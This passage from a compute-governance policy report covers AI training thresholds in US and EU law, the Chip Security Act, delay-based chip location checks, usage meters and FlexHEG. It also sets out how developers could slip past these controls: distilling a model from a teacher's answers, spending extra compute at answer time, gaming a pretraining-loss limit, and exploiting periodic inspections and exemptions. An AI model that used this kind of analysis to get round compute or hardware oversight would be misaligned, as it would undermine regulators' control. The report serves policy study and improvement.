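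**Distillation** means training a new model (the student) on the answers of a more capable one (the teacher). Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 100 billion weights per token. It can generate a trillion tokens of training text with about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A student trained on that text with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would stay below every threshold but might have much of the teacher's ability. If one company trains both models, the teacher still brings that company under the law. Another company could collect the teacher's answers through a public chatbot and stay outside the law. The original RAISE Act had a separate test for distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes. New York dropped the test when it adopted California's definition.

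*Beyond Training* found no threshold law that bases duties on the compute a finished model uses at run time. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to get a very capable model without crossing a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and giving a model unusually large amounts of compute when it answers. Only the last requires no further training. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning, so 50 million such answers take as much compute as a training run at the EU's threshold. The faster memory in new chips makes this kind of computation cheaper.

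### Alternatives to a fixed number

| Alternative | Example | As chips improve | As algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular updating | California's yearly review | Officials can raise the line | Officials can lower the line |
| Training cost | $100 million in SB 1047 | The same money buys more FLOP | The same money buys a more capable model |
| Company size | $500 million revenue in SB 53 | Little effect | Little effect, but small companies can build more capable models |
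| Capability | A limit on how well a model predicts text | Developers reach the limit sooner | Developers reach the limit sooner |
| Number of chips | 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft agreement | Fewer chips reach the limit | The same chips train a more capable model |

#### Regular updating

The EU can update its threshold fairly quickly because the Commission can change it by delegated act, without a full new law, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). In New York, the Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first report is due on 1 January 2027, and then one is due every year, according to the State of California's *Report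 Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department reviewed only comments submitted before June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

Officials would still have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a threshold that rises over time, so that it only ever affects a few systems. To keep the cost of crossing it constant for a chip owner, the threshold would have to rise by about 65% a year, based on the fall in that cost from $93 million to $12 million over four years. To keep covering models of the same capability, it would have to fall almost threefold a year. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would be 4.5 × 10^26 under the first policy and 4.4 × 10^24 under the second, a hundredfold difference. An update helps only if the government knows whether it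 wants to regulate the few largest developers or every model above a certain level of capability.

#### Training cost

The amount of compute that falls under a cost threshold rises automatically as chips improve. On owned hardware, $100 million buys about 10^26 FLOP with H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and 8 × 10^26 FLOP with Rubins in 8-bit arithmetic. The threshold therefore keeps small developers exempt, but it also exempts more capable models each year.

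The price of computing is also unstable. Training with 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic on rented H100s cost $59 million at the contract prices of October 2025 and $114 million on the rental index of early September 2026. A company would have crossed a $100 million threshold only because rents had gone up. A law can reduce this problem by fixing a standard price per chip-hour, but officials would have to revise that price for every new generation of chips.

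#### Company size

Revenue is much easier to check than training compute, and it doesn't depend on chips. Legislators use revenue thresholds mainly to exempt start-ups. A California State Assembly analysis gives that reason for adding a $100 million revenue test to an earlier version of SB 53, and the final law raised the figure to $500 million. New York's amendment to the RAISE Act also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue-based one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

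A revenue test misses laboratories that have raised billions of dollars from investors but sell nothing yet. Such a company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and be subject only to California's lighter duties. A company's investment in computing would be a better guide to what it can build, though harder for outsiders to check.

#### Capability

Legislators care about what models can do, so a threshold based on capability should stay useful longest. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. More efficient chips or algorithms would bring them to that limit sooner without changing what it measures.

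Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could reach the permitted loss and then keep improving the model through reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They support a limit on loss as part of a larger set of rules.

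Tests of what a model can do, such as finding security flaws, are more direct than compute thresholds. But they work only once the model exists, so a developer can't know for certain before training which duties will apply. The criteria for California's review, listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, include whether developers can know this early, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. FLOP meets the first two fairly well. It does poorly on the third because regulators rely on developers' own figures, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

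#### Limits stated in chips

Some proposals limit computers as well as training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four give numbers, and their absolute limits on a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest is a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. It would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and supervise any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

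At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could get there quickly with an unsupervised cluster. That stays true as chips get faster, because the limit is on computing power rather than the number of chips, and so it covers fewer of the faster ones. Two Rubins exceed the limit when measured by 8-bit speed, and four exceed it when measured by 16-bit speed. If the agreement counted each chip at its fastest format, a single Rubin would exceed it. The agreement would therefore need to define an H100-equivalent.

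Enforcing the limit gets harder as chips improve. Sixteen H100s cost over $400,000 without servers, but two Rubins cost perhaps $160,000, and a few generations later an ordinary workstation might exceed the limit. Inspectors would have to supervise far more owners, or the parties would have to raise the limit and accept faster unsupervised training. Better algorithms would also let people do more with the same 16 H100s, so MIRI's draft also restricts some AI research.

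A limit in operations per second that doesn't adjust for numerical precision becomes outdated even faster. The 2023 executive order required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast networking. Reaching that speed took about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. In 4-bit arithmetic it takes 2,860 Rubins, which fit in 40 racks.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that a threshold only has to show regulators which models to examine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what legislators want to regulate and what can be measured. A developer can estimate a model's training FLOP before buying or renting any chips, and a government can ask for that estimate without seeing the model. Developers well below the threshold don't need legal advice about it. *Toward a Global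 Regime for Compute Governance* calls training compute a pragmatic but indirect measure, whose advantages include objectivity and the chance for regulators to intervene early.

How much the errors matter depends on what the rules require above the threshold. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold in California's SB 53, the developer has to write a report. If a dangerous model stays below the European threshold, the Commission can still designate it individually, but first has to find out that it is dangerous. SB 53 gives California no such power. Under an agreement like MIRI's, which prohibits training above the threshold, an error could stop useful research or allow a model that the agreement was written to prevent, so the threshold needs a much stronger justification.

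Anthropic's disclosure weakens the case for a 10^26 threshold, since some leading models now fall below it. The EU's 10^25 threshold still covers them, but it also covers a growing number of developers who are far from the frontier. With 10,000 Rubins, a company could reach it in two days for little more than $1 million, and testing the model for systemic risks might cost as much as training it. A low threshold therefore works best if the first duties it triggers are cheap, such as notifying the regulator and running a standard set of tests, and the expensive duties apply only to models whose test results raise concern.

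## Location checks and other controls built into chips

Export limits and training thresholds both depend on knowing where chips are, who uses them and how much computation they have done. Governments mostly get this information from companies, but chips could supply some of it themselves. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function that reports or restricts a chip's use. It can be built into the chip, its enclosure or its firmware (the basic software that runs the chip's own parts). The simplest example checks which country a chip is in. By the end of 2027, US law could require either this check or an inspection for exported AI chips.

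### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a response to the smuggling of AI chips to China. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, so that officials can find out whether someone has illegally diverted them. These details come from the amendment Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the defence bill in June 2026, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, and the final December text may differ.

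The June text covers the AI chips and computers on Commerce's export list, along with "functionally equivalent" products, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It exempts ordinary processors and network switches.

A chip security mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. Inspectors can periodically visit the buyer's data centre and count the chips. A US company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, can periodically declare that it still has all its chips, as long as it controls their operation, repair and disposal. The Act calls this declaration an attestation, but it isn't the cryptographic proof of the same name. The chip can also exchange signals with a trusted server to show roughly where it is. Commerce may accept other methods too, and may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

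Inspections need no new technology and can be efficient. If a tenth of the 10,000 chips in a data centre are missing, an inspector who asks to see 30 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% are missing, a 95% chance takes about 300 checks. But this works only if the company can't prepare for the visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors also make visits at random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound, and Commerce could address it in its regulations.

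| Deadline after enactment | Step | Date if the bill becomes law at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require | Late July 2027 |
| 270 days | Commerce proposes rules | Late September 2027 |
| 1 year | Final rule; exported chips need a mechanism | End of 2027 |
| 2 years | First assessment of possible improvements, repeated yearly for three years | End of 2028 |
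| 2 years after an assessment | Commerce may require the improvements | End of 2030 for the first assessment |

Lawmakers have weakened the bill since Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. That version gave Commerce 180 days to require a mechanism, according to Rehman. An August 2025 text (US House of Representatives, 2025) allowed a year but still required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The 2026 texts require only a reliable way to verify whether a chip has been diverted, which could be an inspection. Under the March 2026 text, the final rule still had to make companies report chips that fail the check, but under the June text it "may" do so.

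Commerce may also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman thinks this should be compulsory, because the records could later help verify an international agreement. They would also make estimates of the world's chip stock more accurate.

### Megaspeed and the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

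Most of the late support came from a second case, involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought chips from Nvidia. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, and a federal indictment alleges that it helped divert AI technology there, according to The Business Times. The company denies wrongdoing, and the allegations have not been proven in court.

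The case became a political issue after Jensen Huang's past relationship with a former Megaspeed executive was revealed. US officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China has denied. Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that these revelations gave all three chip bills momentum.

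The final text of the defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, but neither chamber had voted on it as of 9 December 2026.

### Measuring distance by delay

To check a chip's location by signal, a trusted server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and because the number is new each time, the chip can't have prepared the reply in advance. The server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

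maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Dividing by two accounts for the round trip. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of delay adds about 150 kilometres to the radius.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Malaysia, just across the border from Singapore, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them 10 milliseconds after sending a request. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. That rules out the Chinese mainland and Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. Light travels a third slower in ordinary optical fibre, which would put the chip within 1,000 kilometres, but a cautious inspector would still use the larger figure because some links are nearly as fast as light in a vacuum.

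If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the radius grows to 3,000 kilometres and includes much of southern China. That doesn't show that the chip is in China, because a congested network or a busy chip could also have caused the delay. A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is outside China, but a slow one is only a reason for officials to investigate further.

Accuracy depends mostly on how close the servers are to the chip. A server a few hundred kilometres away, with a delay of a few milliseconds, can usually identify the right country or group of neighbouring countries, but never the building. The method works poorly near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within a millisecond to rule China out. If the chip takes several milliseconds to calculate its signature, the server can subtract from the delay only the shortest time in which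 any chip could have done it. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle around that server, so using several servers narrows the location to the area where the circles overlap.

The reliability of a location check depends on the chip's key staying secret and the people running the servers being honest. A chip without a network connection can't reply, and some data centres have good reasons to keep their machines offline, so those machines need another kind of check. Location checks also don't identify who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented a B200 in Malaysia over the internet, the chip would pass every location check. The November rule on rented chips is meant to cover that case.

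### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act and a physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that the reaction of Nvidia's own staff in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his account. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

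Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but Nvidia has already built something similar. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The software could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Reuters also reported that the location feature would come first to Blackwell chips, which have better security features for this purpose than Hopper chips.

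Nvidia first offered Fleet Intelligence as an option but reportedly now requires foreign cloud customers to use it. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) dates the company's wider announcement on export controls to 30 November, the week of Huang's testimony. Enforcing the requirement would make Nvidia's past objections to tracking harder to defend and give the company much better records of its honest customers' chips. But monitoring software run by a customer provides weaker evidence than a check by an independent server, and Nvidia, which earns money from each sale, would be the first to see any suspicious results.

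The SIA and Foster may also mean different things by "feasible". Nvidia can almost certainly get a signed reply from a recent chip. Doing this reliably for millions of chips in dozens of countries is harder, because it requires servers near all of them and staff to investigate every chip that fails to respond. Smaller designers may also have less suitable hardware than Nvidia. But the Act as a whole isn't infeasible, because a company could comply through inspections alone.

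Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which the system would verify before the chip could connect. The June text, by contrast, says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would disable a chip outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

### How early each mechanism must enter a roadmap

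Designers can add some of these mechanisms to a finished chip, but they have to plan others from the start. The times in the table are rough estimates based on the usual stages of chip development.

| Mechanism | When designers must decide | Time until first use | Use on chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, such as Fleet Intelligence | At any time | A few months | Yes, if the owner installs it |
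| Firmware, such as a signed location reply | At any time, if the chip has a protected key | Six months to a year | Often, if the owner installs the update |
| New circuits, such as a dedicated usage meter | Before detailed design | About three years | No |
| Tamper-resistant enclosure that works with the chip | During the first plans for the chip, its package and its cooling | Four years or more | No |

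A manufacturer could put a lock or a seal on a server much sooner than that. The enclosure in the last row has to detect an intrusion and then erase the chip's keys or disable the chip, so engineers must design it together with the chip's circuits and power supply.

As of the end of 2026, Nvidia can no longer add circuits to Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. Feynman, due in 2028, is probably within about a year of going to the factory, so adding a new security circuit would risk delaying it. The generation due in 2029 or 2030 is the first that could include one without much disruption.

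The Act's first requirement fits this schedule because it is limited to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. In practice, those techniques are software, firmware and inspections. Commerce could require more in the second round. But if it required a new circuit at the end of 2030 and designers waited for the order, the first chips with that circuit would arrive around the end of 2033.

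Designers can avoid most of this delay by including a small programmable security processor before anyone has agreed on what it should do. They could then add rules through firmware as laws change. Such a processor takes up little of an 800-square-millimetre die, so the main cost is engineering and extra security testing.

### Usage meters and FlexHEG

A usage meter would count a chip's operations and report the total in a signed message. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier examples takes nearly 8,000 chip-years. If the readings from all of a developer's chips added up to less than 10^26 FLOP, a regulator could be sure that the developer had not done such a run on those chips.

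For large developers, the total is less informative. Suppose a company with 20,000 H100s reports that its largest training run of the year took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, its meters would show about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the year. The other 1.9 × 10^26 could have gone into answering customers' questions, small experiments or a second large run that the company didn't report. Records of the traffic between chips would help distinguish these uses, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in step. But the records would also reveal more about the company's business.

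Much of the technology for metering already exists. Accelerators have counters that engineers use to find out why a program is slow, and recent chips can sign messages. Firmware could have the chip sign its counter readings, although designers didn't build the counters to resist an owner who wants a false reading. No government collects signed meter readings from AI chips yet.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed in 2024, would go much further. A secure processor next to each accelerator would observe its instructions and data traffic, check the work against a set of rules, and could block work that breaks them. Tamper-resistant casing would enclose both. The rules might, for example, allow up to 1,000 chips to work together freely but require a licence for more. The guarantees are flexible because the rules are software.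 Changing the rules could require approval from several parties, such as two governments and the chip's owner.

FlexHEG consists mainly of design papers and early research, and no large chip designer has announced a product based on it. The enclosure is probably the hardest part. For decades, banks have used security modules that erase their keys when someone opens them, but those modules draw at most a few tens of watts. A Rubin GPU draws up to 2,300 watts, and its casing would have to let coolant through without giving an intruder a way in.

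A mechanism that can stop a chip must almost never do so by mistake. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day, most of them caused by hardware problems. If each chip's secure processor wrongly stopped it just once in ten years, a cluster that size would have about 4.5 more interruptions a day. Because the chips work in step, each one could halt the whole run until engineers or software replaced the chip. Mechanisms that only report don't interrupt training, and a false report leads only to a phone call or a visit, which is a good reason to start with location checks and meters.

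### Privacy, security and trust

Privacy is a minor concern for location checks but a serious one for meters. Governments already ask exporters where chips are going, and placing a chip within a circle 1,500 kilometres wide reveals little more. But a competitor could use meter data on the time and size of a company's training runs to work out when that company's next model is coming. FlexHEG could reduce this problem by checking the rules inside the enclosure and reporting only whether the chip complied. The June text would also require Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms.

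Security is a bigger concern, particularly for chips with a remote kill switch. A thief or hostile state that obtained the master key to such a switch could disable systems at hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a kill switch would be a flaw that no owner could ever remove. His argument is strong against a kill switch but much weaker against a signed location reply, which gives an attacker no control over the chip.

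Reber also recalled the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 and that let officials decrypt conversations using keys held in reserve. The researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in it in 1994, few people bought it, and the government gave up. A location check is much less intrusive than Clipper was, but buyers would still have to trust that it does only what the designer says, and very few can examine a chip with hundreds of billions of transistors.

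China has already shown how this distrust can affect sales. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, and mentioned American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied having any back doors. Chinese officials may have wanted to protect Huawei anyway, but an American law that requires tracking gives them a better argument. Buyers in other countries have little choice for now, because Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. If that changes, Commerce can waive the Act's requirements where they put too great a burden on US competitiveness. It would first have to find that the requirements conflict with national security and that its other powers aren't enough, and give Congress 30 days' notice, with supporting figures.

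Published designs and independent testing would make these controls easier to trust. For an agreement between the United States and China, both sides would also need to inspect the factories or take apart randomly chosen chips, since neither would rely on a security processor made entirely under the other's control.

### How fast new chips replace old ones

A mechanism that needs new circuits does nothing about the chips already in use. But the stock has been growing so fast that old chips soon make up a small part of it. If every new chip has the feature and nobody retires old ones:

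share of computing power without the feature = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^years

| Growth of the stock per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until less than 10% lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1.9 years |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% | 2.5 years |
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% | 5.7 years |
| 1.2-fold | 83% | 69% | 58% | 12.6 years |

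The first row uses Epoch AI's older growth estimate, and the second is closer to the current rate. The lower rows show what could happen if money, power or memory runs short. If growth is slow, a government might have to wait a decade for new chips to replace the old ones, unless owners retire them.

If designers started work on a new circuit at the end of 2026, the first chips with it would arrive around the end of 2029. The share of computing power without it would then fall below 10% in mid-2032 if total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, or in 2035 if it grew 1.5-fold a year. Firmware that also works on existing chips could reach most of the recent stock before the first new chips went on sale.

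These percentages refer to computing power. Old chips' share of the total number of chips falls much more slowly. Suppose the owners of 100 H100s add enough Rubins in a year to increase their computing power 2.5-fold. The additional 150 H100-equivalents are only 17 Rubins, so the old chips provide 40% of the computing power but make up 85% of the chips. An inspector who has to visit every chip without a location check would still have to visit most of them.

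Even a small share of chips without usage meters could provide a lot of computing power. On current trends, the world will have about 120 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. If every new chip had a meter from then on, the unmetered share would fall to 6% three years later, but all 120 million could still be running. One per cent of them could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in two and a half days. Newer chips would eventually make the old ones uneconomical to run, but that matters little to someone willing to pay for the electricity to avoid a rule.

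### Custom chips and chips that stay in the United States

The table assumes that every new chip has the feature, which the Chip Security Act would not require. The June text applies only to exports and to transfers within or between foreign countries, and it expressly excludes chips in the United States. About 72% of the computing power added worldwide for AI since 2022 is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's figures. If that share stays the same, the Act would cover at most 28% of new computing power, and in practice less, because that 28% includes Huawei's chips. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, chips with the feature could make up at most 17% of it after one year and 24% after two.

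Custom chips are even less likely to need a check. Google's Ironwood, Amazon's Trainium3 and Microsoft's Maia 200 are far above the performance limit of Commerce's export list, so the Act would cover them if they left the country. But Anthropic's cluster of Trainium2 chips in Indiana would be exempt as long as it stayed there. Shipping chips to their own data centres abroad would count as an export for Amazon or Google, but they could probably meet the requirement by declaring periodically that they still had the chips, without changing the design.

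This is reasonable for catching smugglers, because a location check would achieve little on a chip that never leaves Amazon's control. But Google already sells TPUs, and Amazon's planned sales of Trainium3 would start at about the same time as the Act's first requirement. Their customers abroad would then need inspections or signal-based checks, as Nvidia's customers would. A chip sold in the United States and later smuggled abroad would have a built-in check only if its designer had included one in every unit. Nvidia may well do that anyway, because making one version of a chip is simpler than making two.

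The exemption is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the same mechanisms to limit or verify AI training. Most of the largest training runs take place in the United States, often on custom chips, and the Act would produce no information about them. A training limit would need a separate law that covered chips both in the United States and abroad and applied to Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. China would be unlikely to accept meters on its chips under an agreement that left out American ones.
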